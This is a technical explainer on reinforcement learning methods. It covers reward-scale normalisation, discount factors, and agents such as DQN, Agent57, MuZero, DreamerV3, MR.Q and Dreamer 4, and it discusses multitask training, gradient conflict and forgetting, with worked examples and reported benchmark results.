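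Training uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Its gradient for the score that the network gives bin j is

pⱼ − wⱼ

where pⱼ is the predicted probability and wⱼ the target weight. This difference always lies between −1 and 1, whether the bin stands for a return of 1 or of 1000. Task B's 1000-fold advantage therefore disappears at the network's output. *Stop Regressing* (2024) made the general case for training value functions this way.

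The cost is that someone has to choose the range of the bins. With a narrow range the network can't represent large returns, and with a wide one it may have only a few useful bins for a low-scoring game. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, keep a fixed range by rescaling each task's rewards. Leaving out a correction for exploration, they use

scaled reward = r × V_max / G_max

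where V_max is the top of the range and G_max the largest return so far in that task, ignoring its sign. Dividing by a positive constant leaves the best policy alone. But G_max never goes down, so one freak return can make all later rewards in that task small.

### Keeping exploration in proportion

The scale of the returns also affects exploration. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing actions more randomly. If the bonus has a fixed weight, it may overwhelm the returns in a task where they are around 0.01 and have no effect in one where they are around 1000.

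DreamerV3 therefore divides the returns by the larger of 1 and S when it updates the policy, where

S = running average of (95th percentile − 5th percentile of the returns)

Using percentiles keeps a few extreme returns from setting the scale. If 99 of 100 returns lie between 0 and 10 and the other is 1000, S is at most about 10, while the full range is about 1000. The lower limit of 1 is for sparse rewards, where an agent that has found nothing yet has returns close to zero, and dividing by their tiny spread would turn estimation errors into large updates. But the limit also keeps returns much smaller than 1 small compared with the bonus. This scaling doesn't change which policy has the highest return, but it does change how much return the agent gives up for randomness.

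Developers of language-model agents often use a method called GRPO, which normalises rewards within a group of attempts at the same problem:

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The method subtracts the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same task from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts pass and failures get a reward of 0, each pass is scaled to 1.73 and each failure to −0.58, whether the original reward for a pass is 1 or 1000. If only one attempt passes, its scaled reward is 3.87, so the method gives extra weight to rare successes.

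Which results go into the mean and standard deviation can greatly affect performance. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), several language models with different roles work together on search tasks. They scored 28.0 on average when they all shared one mean and one standard deviation. Giving each model its own mean raised the score to 39.1, and giving each its own mean and standard deviation raised it to 43.8. Separate standard deviations alone achieved most of that gain, with a score of 42.9.

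Other normalisations can change the goal. *MedGRPO* (2025), which trains a model on several medical video tasks, passes each task's score through an S-shaped curve so that median performance always gets a reward of 0.5. This makes easy and hard tasks comparable, but the same improvement in score raises the reward less near the top of the curve than in the middle.

### Which remedies matter in current agents

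Ablations, in which researchers remove one component and train again, have produced mixed results. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that return normalisation and two-hot prediction both helped DreamerV3 across 14 tasks, though a component of the world model's training mattered more. Sullivan and colleagues found that adding symlog to PPO helped dramatically on Atari without reward clipping, but two-hot targets made results worse, even when combined with symlog. On the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns already lie between 0 and 1000, none of the methods improved on ordinary PPO when added alone. Designers whose rewards are already on a common scale may not need these methods.

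On nine tasks for a simulated humanoid, Nauman and colleagues tried every combination of three changes: a larger value network, a cross-entropy loss with rescaled rewards, and a learned description of each task. They credit the larger network with about 60% of the improvement, which leaves about 40% for the other two. All nine tasks use the same body, so reward scale might matter more in a collection as varied as MMBench.

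Two results from 2026 suggest that how often each task appears in training can matter more than the loss. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, predict rewards and values by classification and don't normalise the rewards. Their agent, EZ-M, did worst when they removed its separate store of experience for each task, though they didn't test it without classification. Many agents replay experience with large prediction errors more often, so in a shared store a task with large rewards can be replayed much more than the others, even if the loss treats them equally. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did test removing classification, on simulated warehouse tasks with very different returns. Drawing each training batch from a single task, instead of a balanced mix, reduced performance by about 37%,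 more than replacing classification with squared error did.

A simple method may therefore be enough. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) describes how MR.Q, the agent that beat Newt on MMBench, divides rewards by the average reward in its stored experience. MR.Q updates this average only when it refreshes the network that supplies its training targets, so the scale stays fixed between refreshes. Newt instead uses cross-entropy on log-transformed values.

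No method is safe at every scale, though. In Luo's test, PopArt raised A2C's score from 0.002 to 0.996 when rewards were multiplied by 1000. With very small rewards, the score stayed near zero, although PopArt should in theory have helped there too. Even a small change to a normalising constant can matter. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trains a model to write solver programs and divides its reward by an estimate of the best possible result. Replacing that estimate with another reasonable one cut the average pass rate from 97.8% to 70.4%. Two of the three runs fell below 60% and the third reached 98.5%, so someone doing a single run could easily have missed the problem.

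### The discount factor is part of the goal

Rewards of equal size can still count very differently if they arrive at different times. The table shows how much a reward of 1 adds to the current return, depending on when it arrives.

| Steps until the reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.997 (DreamerV3) | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

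Suppose an agent can have 100 points now or 1,000 points after 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth 0.04 points now, so the agent should take the 100 points. With a discount factor of 0.999, the later reward is worth 368 points, so the agent should wait. For a reward ten times as large, the agent should wait at most 229 steps with the lower discount factor and 2,301 with the higher one. At Atari's 15 decisions a second, those limits are about 15 seconds and two and a half minutes.

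The choice of discount factor γ makes little difference in Pong or Breakout, where the result of a move is usually clear within seconds. It can determine how well an agent plays games with late rewards, such as Solaris and Skiing. In Skiing, the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run, so an agent with too low a γ has almost no incentive to steer through the gates.

Raising γ makes the values larger and leaves the agent to work out which of many more earlier actions led to a reward. A reward of 1 at every step, for example, has a return of 100 at a γ of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Using one γ for all tasks also affects them unequally, because episodes in MMBench last from 25 to 1,000 steps. At 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a 100-step episode is worth 0.37 at the start, while one at the end of a 1,000-step episode is worth almost nothing. For this reason, Hansen and colleagues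 gave each task its own γ, using the usual value for its domain where there was one. Nauman and colleagues got strong results without such adjustments.

Benchmarks usually add up the score without discounting. An agent can therefore maximize its discounted reward and still score poorly, because it took a small early reward instead of a larger later one.

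## Choosing a learning algorithm that needs no retuning

Putting rewards on one scale removes only one of several reasons to retune an algorithm for each task. Fujimoto and colleagues compare the standard settings of Rainbow, a common choice for Atari, with those of TD3, a common choice for simulated robots. TD3's learning rate is 16 times higher, its training batches are three times larger, and it starts with 1,000 random steps, compared with 20,000 for Rainbow. Someone with a new task can't tell which settings to start from, and each guess takes a full training run to check.

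The agents in this section use the same algorithm and settings for every task, but train a new network for each one. DQN, Agent57 and MuZero are now mostly of historical interest, though nearly every later agent reuses parts of them.

### DQN

DQN uses a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a ball responds to it anywhere on the screen. In the 2015 version, the first layer has 32 filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. Two more convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units follow, and the last layer outputs one Q-value for each joystick move.

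Two additions made this network trainable. The first is a replay memory, which holds the last million transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. After every four decisions, DQN trains on 32 transitions drawn at random, so it uses each one about eight times. Random draws also break up long runs of nearly identical frames, which would otherwise bias the network towards whatever was happening in the game at the time.

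The second addition is a target network, which keeps the Q-learning targets from shifting with every adjustment to the weights. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network and replaces this copy only once every 10,000 updates. The loss for one transition is

L(w) = [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w⁻) − Q(s, a; w) ]²

where w stands for the weights in training and w⁻ for those of the frozen copy. If the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, the copy's best value for the next state is 5 and the current estimate is 4, then the target is 4.95 and the loss is 0.95², or about 0.90. Training changes only w.

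Replay mattered more than the target network. In a shorter test on Breakout, DQN scored 317 with both additions, 241 without the target network, 10 without replay and 3 with neither.

DQN was trained on 49 games with the same settings, for 200 million frames each, and reached over 75% of the professional tester's score on 29 of them. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where random moves almost never reach the first reward. Its settings also didn't carry over to every problem. *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* trains DQN on a navigation task with a memory of just 3,000 experiences, and moves the target network 1% of the way towards the current one at each update.

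### Agent57 and the price of the last few games

DQN has one discount factor and explores by making random moves. Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, trains a family of 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on an exploration bonus. It extends Never Give Up, the agent whose bonuses reward unfamiliar screens. The most exploratory policies have a discount factor of about 0.99, while the one that ignores the bonus has 0.9999 and so takes account of rewards thousands of decisions away. Agent57 also learns the value of the game's reward and the value of the bonus in separate networks, then adds them:

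Q = Q_game + β Q_bonus

Here β is the policy's weight on the bonus. Separate networks keep a large, noisy bonus from spoiling the estimates for the game itself.

A controller picks one of the 32 policies at the start of each episode. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must work out which of several slot machines pays best. Much of the time, it chooses the policy with the highest value of

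average recent game score + √(ln n / nⱼ)

where n is the number of recent episodes and nⱼ is how many of them used policy j. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1. Over the last 100 episodes, policy A has averaged 0.6 in 50 episodes and policy B has averaged 0.5 in 5. A gets 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90 and B gets 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, so the controller tries B again. It drops old episodes from the count because the policies keep changing as they learn. Early in training this tends to favour exploratory policies, and later the ones that score well, without anyone setting a schedule for each game.

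Agent57 was the first agent to pass the human reference on all 57 Atari games, though some of its margins were thin. In Skiing, *Agent57* (2020) gives an average of −4,203 with a standard deviation of 608, against the human's −4,337. In Solaris, the other game with very late rewards, the agent scored 44,200, over three times the human's 12,327.

Agent57 needed about 80 billion frames to pass the human reference on all 57 games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored 3,094 in Alien after a billion frames, less than half the human reference of 7,128, and 252,890 after 90 billion. The paper also introduces MEME, a successor that scored 41,049 in Alien after 200 million frames and passed the human reference on all 57 games within about 390 million. Much of the training Agent57 needed was therefore due to inefficient learning rather than the difficulty of the games.

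### How MuZero plans

DQN and Agent57 are model-free, meaning they learn values or policies without learning to predict what the environment will do. MuZero is model-based, but its model predicts only the quantities that matter for planning rather than the next screen, according to the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

MuZero has three learned functions. The first turns recent frames into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and returns a value and a probability for each action. Before each move, MuZero uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures. It starts at the current state and follows actions that look valuable, have a high predicted probability or have rarely been tried. When it reaches a state not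 yet in the tree, it adds that state, estimates its value and uses the estimate to update the average value of each action along the path. On Atari it repeats this process 50 times per move.

Suppose 30 of the 50 passes began with "left", 15 with "right" and 5 with "fire". MuZero would favour "left", and the fractions 60%, 30% and 10% would become a training target for the network's action probabilities, so that the next search starts from better guesses. To train the model, MuZero runs it forward over five recorded steps and compares its predictions with the rewards, later returns and search results that followed.

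MuZero's model isn't trained to reconstruct the screen, so it can ignore scenery. But it learns only from rewards, values and search results, which provide very little information before the agent finds a reward. Searching ahead doesn't help the agent find a reward that is absent from the model's training data. In the 200-million-frame comparison in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, MuZero scores 0 in Pitfall and about −30,000 in Skiing, where random play scores −17,098.

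### DreamerV3 step by step

DreamerV3 also learns a model, but trains it to reconstruct the agent's observations, so the model can learn from every step. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025; the *Nature* version) describes three parts that train at the same time: a world model, a critic that estimates returns, and an actor that chooses actions.

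1. An encoder compresses the current observation into a code z, a set of discrete symbols.
2. A recurrent network updates a memory h from the previous memory, code and action. Together, h and z make up the state that the actor and critic use.
3. Other networks predict the next code from h alone, and the reward, whether the episode continues and the original observation from h and z.
4. Starting from states in the replay memory, the actor and the world model generate imagined sequences of 16 steps, without calling the real environment.
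5. The critic learns to estimate returns from these sequences and, with a smaller weight, from recorded ones.
6. The actor learns to make an imagined action more likely if its return beat the critic's estimate, and less likely if it fell short.

The world model is hard to train with fixed settings because it has two aims that pull against each other. The codes should contain enough detail to redraw the observation, but they should also be easy to predict. An encoder that gave every image the same code would make prediction perfect and useless. DreamerV3 therefore minimises

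prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss covers the observation, the reward and the continuation signal. The other two losses measure the mismatch between the code predicted from memory and the code the encoder produces after seeing the image. The dynamics loss trains the predictor to match the encoder, while the representation loss, at a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce more predictable codes. Once the mismatch falls below about 1.44 bits, DreamerV3 ignores both of these losses and trains the world model on the prediction loss alone. Earlier world models needed a different balance between the losses for detailed three-dimensional scenes than for simple games in which a single pixel could matter. Hafner and colleagues report that combining the small representation weight with the 1.44-bit threshold made one balance work for both.

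The critic's target mixes its own estimates with returns worked out from later imagined steps. In simplified form,

target = reward + γ × (0.05 × critic's estimate + 0.95 × target from the following step)

If the reward is 1, the critic's estimate is 8, and the next step's target is 10, the current step's target is 1 + 0.997 × 9.9, or about 10.9.

DreamerV3's 16 imagined steps cover only 0.8 seconds of Minecraft. With γ at 0.997 and a constant reward, they account for about 5% of the return, and the critic estimates the rest. The world model therefore gives the actor plenty of practice in short sequences of actions rather than in the whole route to a diamond. The critic's values connect those sequences to later rewards. When DreamerV3 plays, the actor picks actions directly, without a search like MuZero's.

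### What DreamerV3 achieved, and where it failed

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains. It matched or beat the specialised algorithms in nearly all of them and beat PPO in every one. Each run used a single Nvidia A100 GPU, and the preprint gives the budget for each domain. A replay ratio of 32 means the agent trains on 32 recorded steps for each new one it collects.

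| Domain | Tasks | Environment steps | Replay ratio | Network size (parameters) | GPU-days per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft diamond | 1 | 100 million | 32 | 200 million | 8.9 |
| DMLab | 30 | 100 million | 32 | 200 million | 2.9 |
| Procgen | 16 | 50 million | 64 | 200 million | 16.1 |
| Atari | 57 | 200 million | 32 | 200 million | 7.7 |
| Atari 100k | 26 | 400,000 | 128 | 200 million | 0.1 |
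| BSuite (small diagnostic tests) | 23 | varies | 1,024 | 200 million | 0.5 |
| DMControl, state observations | 18 | 500,000 | 512 | 12 million | 0.3 |
| DMControl, images | 20 | 1 million | 512 | 12 million | 0.1 |

In the preprint, DreamerV3's median human-normalised score on Atari is 830%, compared with 693% for MuZero and 180% for PPO. On DMLab, its capped mean of 71.4% beats IMPALA's 66.3%, even though IMPALA had ten times as much training. IMPALA reached 85.1% only after 10 billion steps.

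DreamerV3 still performs poorly in the four Atari games that earlier agents took longest to master. It scored 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human reference is 4,753, and 0 in Pitfall, where the reference is 6,464. In Solaris it got less than half the human score, and in Skiing its score of −29,965 was far worse than random play. Agent57 had passed the human reference in all four, with vastly more training. DreamerV3's median of 830% is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on a task resembling these games.

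BSuite isolates this weakness in a test called Deep Sea, where the agent descends a grid one row at a time and reaches the treasure only if every move is correct. With 20 rows, random moves succeed about once in a million episodes, and small penalties along the correct route discourage the agent from trying it. DreamerV3 scored 0.00 on this test, while Bootstrapped DQN, which was built for this kind of exploration, scored 1.00. DreamerV3 did best in the tests of memory and of robustness to reward scale.

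The Minecraft result drew the most attention. DreamerV3 was the first agent to get diamonds without recordings of human play or a hand-made sequence of lessons. It found at least one in each of its ten training runs, but by the end of training it still got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes to get one, according to Scientific American (2025). OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, learned from human recordings and used 720 GPUs for nine days, while DreamerV3 used one GPU for the same time.

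DreamerV3 also had more help than "from scratch" might suggest. The environment gave a reward of 1 for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond, such as a log, a furnace and an iron pickaxe, which guided the agent towards it. Blocks also broke within a few steps, whereas in the normal game the player must hold the mouse button for hundreds of steps. Hafner and colleagues calculate that an untrained agent choosing among 25 actions would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ of doing this for 400 consecutive steps. The comparison between algorithms is still fair because PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA had the same help. They never found a diamond and averaged 5.1, 6.3 and 7.1 points per episode, respectively, while DreamerV3 averaged 9.1.

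### MR.Q: a model for learning features

A world model lets an agent practise in imagination, and learning to predict also forces its network to learn useful features of the environment. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that most of the benefit comes from these features. Their agent MR.Q, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, learns to predict like a model-based agent but never plans or practises in imagination.

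The idea rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose the agent describes each state and action by a list of features z, that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, z·w, and that the next list of features is zM for some table of numbers M. The reward one step later is then zM·w, the one after that is zM²·w, and so on. Adding them up with discounting gives

Q = z·w + γ zM·w + γ² zM²·w + … = z·(w + γMw + γ²M²w + …)

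The bracket is the same for every state, so Q is also a weighted sum of the features. With a single feature z, a reward of 2z, a next feature of 0.5z and γ = 0.9, Q is 2z / (1 − 0.45), or about 3.6z. The value can therefore be computed from features that predict the reward and the next features. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that the error in Q is at most the prediction errors multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). This multiplier is 100 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is weak unless the predictions are very accurate.

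Real environments don't follow such simple rules, so MR.Q uses the algebra as a guide. One network turns the observation into features, and a second combines these with an action. A linear layer then predicts the next state's features, the reward and whether the episode ends, over several steps. A value network and a policy network learn from the features by ordinary model-free methods. The value network is nonlinear, to make up for what the algebra leaves out. When Fujimoto and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum, the average score on DMControl with state observations fell by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

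They tested MR.Q with one set of settings on 118 environments, ten runs each.

| Benchmark | Practice | Result for MR.Q |
|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion, 5 tasks | 1 million steps | Slightly behind TD7, a specialised algorithm |
| DMControl with states, 28 tasks | 500,000 decisions | Best |
| DMControl with images, 28 tasks | 500,000 decisions | Best |
| Atari, 57 games | 2.5 million decisions | Behind DreamerV3, ahead of PPO, DQN and Rainbow |

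DreamerV3's network for Atari is 40 times as large as MR.Q's, so MR.Q may still be the better choice when compute is limited. The Atari test allowed only 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual number, so it doesn't show how the two would compare after longer training. Fujimoto and colleagues say MR.Q isn't equipped for hard exploration or for tasks in which the agent must remember things it can no longer see.

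### Does an agent need to use its model?

MR.Q combines elements of model-based and model-free agents, and its results support the view that prediction matters mainly for the features it produces. Without predictive training, MR.Q's score fell by 0.19 on DMControl with states and by 0.78 on Atari, where 1 is the human reference. DreamerV3's ablations also support this view. Performance fell much further when Hafner and colleagues stopped observation reconstruction from shaping the world model's features than when they stopped reward and value prediction from doing so.

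Planning may still be useful. Fujimoto and colleagues note that common benchmarks may be too simple to reveal its benefits, and they point to Go, where search was central to DeepMind's success. They also used simulators, where an agent can easily get more practice by playing more. Imagined practice should matter most where real practice is dangerous, slow or impossible.

Dreamer 4, from September 2025, is a test of that case. It learned to get diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game at all during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes three phases:

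1. A world model with 2 billion parameters learns to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, given the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The model learns to predict which action a player would take and which reward would follow, for each of 20 tasks such as mining iron.
3. The policy practises inside the world model, which stays fixed. Training makes actions that did better than expected more likely and others less likely, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play.

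In 1,000 hour-long test episodes in the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and got a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is imprecise because it is based on only seven successes, but the pickaxe results are reliable. The best comparison agent, a version of Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 trained to imitate players, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

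The paper also compares Dreamer 4 before and after the third phase, which separates the benefit of the world model's features from that of imagined practice. Even without imagined practice, imitation worked better with the world model's features than with Gemma 3's, in line with Fujimoto and colleagues' argument. Imagined practice then raised the success rates further, especially for the hardest items, and made the agent faster. So when an agent can't practise for real, running the model seems to add a benefit beyond that of good features.

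Dreamer 4's 0.7% isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%. Dreamer 4 used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and had twice as long, but it also learned from people and followed a fixed list of prompts for which item to get next. Training it took 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips. Its world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and the contents of the inventory sometimes change for no reason. People could complete 14 of the 16 tasks they tried inside the simulation.

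Most of the recordings may not need action labels, which could make it easier to use ordinary video. With labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model gained 85% to 100% of the benefit of full labelling, depending on the measure of image quality. But the agent itself learned from fully labelled recordings, and only in Minecraft.

### Learning rules found by machine

People designed all the update rules described so far. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a computer search for one. In their system, a second neural network, the meta-network, replaces a formula such as the Bellman update. It takes in the agent's recent rewards, actions and predictions and outputs targets, and the agent adjusts its policy and predictions towards them. Some of those predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the search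 can produce new quantities that play a similar role to a value function.

To train the meta-network, Oh and colleagues ran many agents in many environments, all learning by its current rule. They then adjusted the rule in the direction that would have raised the agents' scores, and repeated the process. The rule they found using the 57 Atari games, Disco57, outperformed MuZero and DreamerV3 on those games. Because this is partly a result on its own training set, better evidence is that Disco57 also did very well on Procgen, which the search had not used. Adding Procgen and DMLab to the search produced a second rule, Disco103, which did better than Disco57 on some benchmarks that neither search had used.

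Someone who adopts such a rule benefits from a very large tuning effort without repeating it, but failures are harder to diagnose. An engineer can check whether a discount factor is too low, but a network that produces training targets has no labelled setting like this to check.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (November 2026) suggests that some of these tasks may not need reinforcement learning at all. Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave the coding agent Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the source code of an environment and had it write a program to act as the policy. Codex could test and revise the program, but the finished version got only the observations that a trained agent would get. The table shows how many environment steps each method took to reach a target score.

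| Task | Model-free agent | DreamerV3 | Program by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door (DoorKey) | never (DQN) | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Remember an object (Memory) | never (DQN) | never | 1,221 |
| Land a spacecraft without wind (LunarLander) | 2.1 million (PPO) | 1.1 million | 20,316 |
| Walk on two legs (BipedalWalker) | 633,333 (PPO) | 2.2 million | 529,773 |

The programs did best where a few clear rules solve the task, and their advantage nearly disappeared in walking. With enough practice, DreamerV3 outscored the programs on both versions of the walking task. In a separate test with recorded data, programs for simulated running robots averaged 59.9, while the best learning algorithm, CQL, averaged 80.6. The step counts also leave out the computation that Codex used, and its training data may well have included these popular environments and solutions to them.

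The method needs readable source code for the environment, so it can be used in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. Where the code is available and the task has a clear logical structure, it now makes sense to try a written program before spending days on training.

### What "one set of settings" leaves out

DreamerV3 uses the same learning rate, discount factor and loss weights for every task. But its replay ratio ranges from 32 to 1,024 because, according to the preprint, the researchers chose it to fit each benchmark's step budget. They also used a smaller network for DMControl, to save time rather than to raise the score. Someone with a new task still has to choose a replay ratio and a network size. Neither choice should need much tuning, since larger networks and higher replay ratios reliably improved results in Hafner and colleagues' tests. The choices mostly determine how much computation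 training uses.

The form of the observations also matters. MR.Q uses one encoder for images and another for lists of numbers. Each benchmark comes with settings for frame skipping, image size and permitted actions that researchers have worked out over years. Nobody has yet done this for a new robot. Some choices are also missing from the papers. When Hafner and colleagues ran TD-MPC2, a rival model-based agent, they found that its code stacked frames and randomly altered the training images. Both steps were crucial to its performance but were missing from its paper.

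Researchers sometimes adjust a setting for a single game. For example, an agent called IRIS used a separate exploration setting for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. On the two-hour Atari test, IRIS scored 31 in Freeway and DreamerV3 scored 0.

The choice of tasks can also hide failures. The 20 DMControl tasks used to test DreamerV3 include neither the humanoid nor the dog, the two most complicated bodies in the collection. Fujimoto and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on tasks with both bodies and found that it failed to learn them at all. It also did worse than TD3 on Gym's locomotion tasks, even though Gym and DMControl use the same physics simulator. Design decisions can become fitted to a benchmark too. Training their own agent, MR.Q, to predict only one step ahead instead of several raised its Gym score slightly, by 0.07, but lowered its Atari score by 0.33, so a team that tested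 only on Gym would have kept the worse version.

The best way to check whether an algorithm needs retuning is to run it on a benchmark that played no part in choosing its settings. Minecraft was close to such a benchmark for DreamerV3, because training took too long to allow much tuning and Hafner and colleagues used their default settings. They adapted the environment, though, so the result supports the claim that the learning settings transfer, but not that the whole setup does.

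### Matching the algorithm to the task

How easily the agent can collect experience usually narrows the choice most. If a simulator runs thousands of steps a second, PPO is a sensible first attempt. It runs about ten times faster than DreamerV3 at a replay ratio of 32, so a designer can find mistakes in the reward sooner. If experience is hard to collect, MR.Q and DreamerV3 learn more from each step, and the choice between them depends largely on whether the task needs memory. None of the agents that need less compute reliably handles very sparse rewards, so in those tasks it is often better to add milestones or demonstrations than to change the algorithm.

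| Algorithm | Real interaction needed | Compute | Observations | Sparse rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A lot, so best with a fast simulator | Low | Images or numbers | Weak |
| MR.Q | Little: up to 2.5 million decisions in its tests | Low | Images or numbers, if recent observations show everything relevant | Weak |
| DreamerV3 | Little to moderate | One GPU, from hours to 16 days | Images or numbers, including tasks that need memory | Good with rewarded milestones, poor without |
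| MEME | Hundreds of millions of frames | High | Images; tested on Atari | Strong |
| Dreamer 4 | None, but needs thousands of hours of recordings | Hundreds of TPUs | Video | Good if the recordings contain successes |
| Program written by a coding agent | Very little for rule-like tasks | Language-model use instead of training | Mostly numbers or symbols, plus the environment's source code | Good if the code reveals the goal |

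## Training one network on many tasks and testing it on new ones

DreamerV3 and MR.Q use the same hyperparameters for every task but train a new network for each one. An agent that has learned to open a drawer starts again from random weights to learn to open a door. A single network trained on both tasks could reuse what they have in common, and might then open a cupboard with little or no further training. It could also perform worse on both tasks than two separate networks.

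### Why sharing a network can hurt

Take two tasks, A and B, and a network with only two weights. After a batch of experience, A's loss would fall fastest if the weights changed in the direction a = (4, 1), and B's if they changed in the direction b = (−2, 1). Both tasks would increase the second weight, but they disagree about the first. For a small step, a task's loss falls by roughly

step size × (the task's own direction · the actual change)

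where the dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up. The dot product of a and b is 4 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −7. Because it is negative, a step along either direction hurts the other task, and researchers say that the gradients conflict.

Joint training normally adds the two directions, which gives (2, 2). With a step size of 0.01, A's loss falls by 0.10, but B's rises by 0.02. PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, first removes the part of each direction that opposes the other:

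a − (a · b / b · b) b = (4, 1) + 7/5 × (−2, 1) = (1.2, 2.4)

This is at right angles to b, so it no longer hurts B. The same operation turns b into (−0.35, 1.41), and adding the two results helps both tasks.

| Update | Direction | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (4, 1) | −0.17 | +0.07 |
| B only | (−2, 1) | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Sum of both | (2, 2) | −0.10 | +0.02 |
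| PCGrad | (0.85, 3.81) | −0.07 | −0.02 |

PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every task and compares them in pairs, and 200 tasks make 19,900 pairs. The combined step hurts task B here partly because gradient a is almost twice as long as b. If the two were equally long, a small step along their sum couldn't hurt either task, which is one reason PopArt and other ways of equalising reward scales help. With more than two tasks, equal lengths don't always prevent this harm. Among 200 tasks with equally long gradients, a task whose gradient conflicts with most of the others is still hurt.

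Hansen and colleagues built Newt, an agent for the 200 tasks of MMBench, and found that larger networks and larger training batches both improved its performance up to a point. A batch of 128 sequences can't include all 200 tasks, so each update favours the tasks in its batch.

Tasks also differ in how quickly a network can learn them. If each gets equal practice, much of it soon goes to tasks the agent has already mastered. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained a racing drone on many simulated tracks at once and replaced a track when its reward stopped changing. A fixed reward threshold wouldn't have worked, because a good reward on one track may be a poor one on another. Compared with keeping the same tracks, their method raised a combined measure of success and speed by 10%, while replacing tracks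 at random lowered it by 3%. But reward also stays flat on a track the agent can't fly at all, so the method can drop tracks the agent hasn't learned. This does little harm when a program can generate new tracks, but a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks doesn't allow replacements.

### Forgetting

The first row of the table also shows how a network forgets. When it trains only on A, nothing in the training preserves its performance on B. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) measured this by training a small DreamerV3 agent on simple grid worlds, one after another. Learning a second task reduced the score on the first from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27 in three runs.

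One remedy for forgetting is to keep all the old experience in the replay memory. In a sequence of four tasks, this preserved performance on three, but the score on the other, finding a gap in a wall, fell to between 0.25 and 0.51. The world model still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded steps in that task about as well as when the agent had just learned it. Only the actor, the part that chooses actions, had got worse.

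Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained the actor in imagination. Reinforcement learning did not restore the lost skill in any of the three runs. Copying the best quarter of the actor's imagined attempts restored it in all three, without any new practice in the real environment. When the agent rehearsed old tasks this way throughout training, it could still do all four, using about 15% more computation. The study is small, but it shows that stored experience doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps the behaviour.

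*Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* describes a method that stores the best recorded attempts at each of 70 old tasks. While the network learns ten new tasks, a penalty discourages its predictions, values and actions on those recordings from drifting from the original network's. The method also restricts weight changes to combinations of directions that the network learned from the old tasks.

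### Joint training by trial and error

Training on all the tasks at once avoids most forgetting, but it requires having every task from the start. Espeholt and colleagues at DeepMind made this practical in 2018 with IMPALA. Many copies of the agent play the games and send their experience to a learner. These copies use slightly outdated weights, so IMPALA corrects for the difference. If a copy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.2, IMPALA multiplies the update by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. It caps this ratio at 1.

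One network trained on all the DMLab-30 levels did slightly better than 30 networks trained separately, but sharing a network across 57 Atari games lowered the median human-normalised score from 192% to 59.7%. The DMLab levels share their controls and first-person view, while Atari games have little in common apart from the joystick.

Newt, from 2025, is a world model with 20 million weights that learns in two stages:

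1. It trains on demonstrations of all 200 tasks, learning to predict rewards, values and its own next internal state, and to copy the demonstrated actions.
2. It practises all the tasks in parallel, choosing actions by planning with the model. Its planner initially stays close to the copied behaviour, and this restriction fades over the first 12% of training. Half of every training batch still comes from the demonstrations.

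After 100 million steps, Newt's average score was 0.438, well above those of PPO and FastTD3, a version of TD3 built for fast simulators. But on Atari, MuJoCo and Box2D, it often did little better than a network that only copied the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suspect that these tasks are too different for training on one to improve performance on another, which would fit IMPALA's results.

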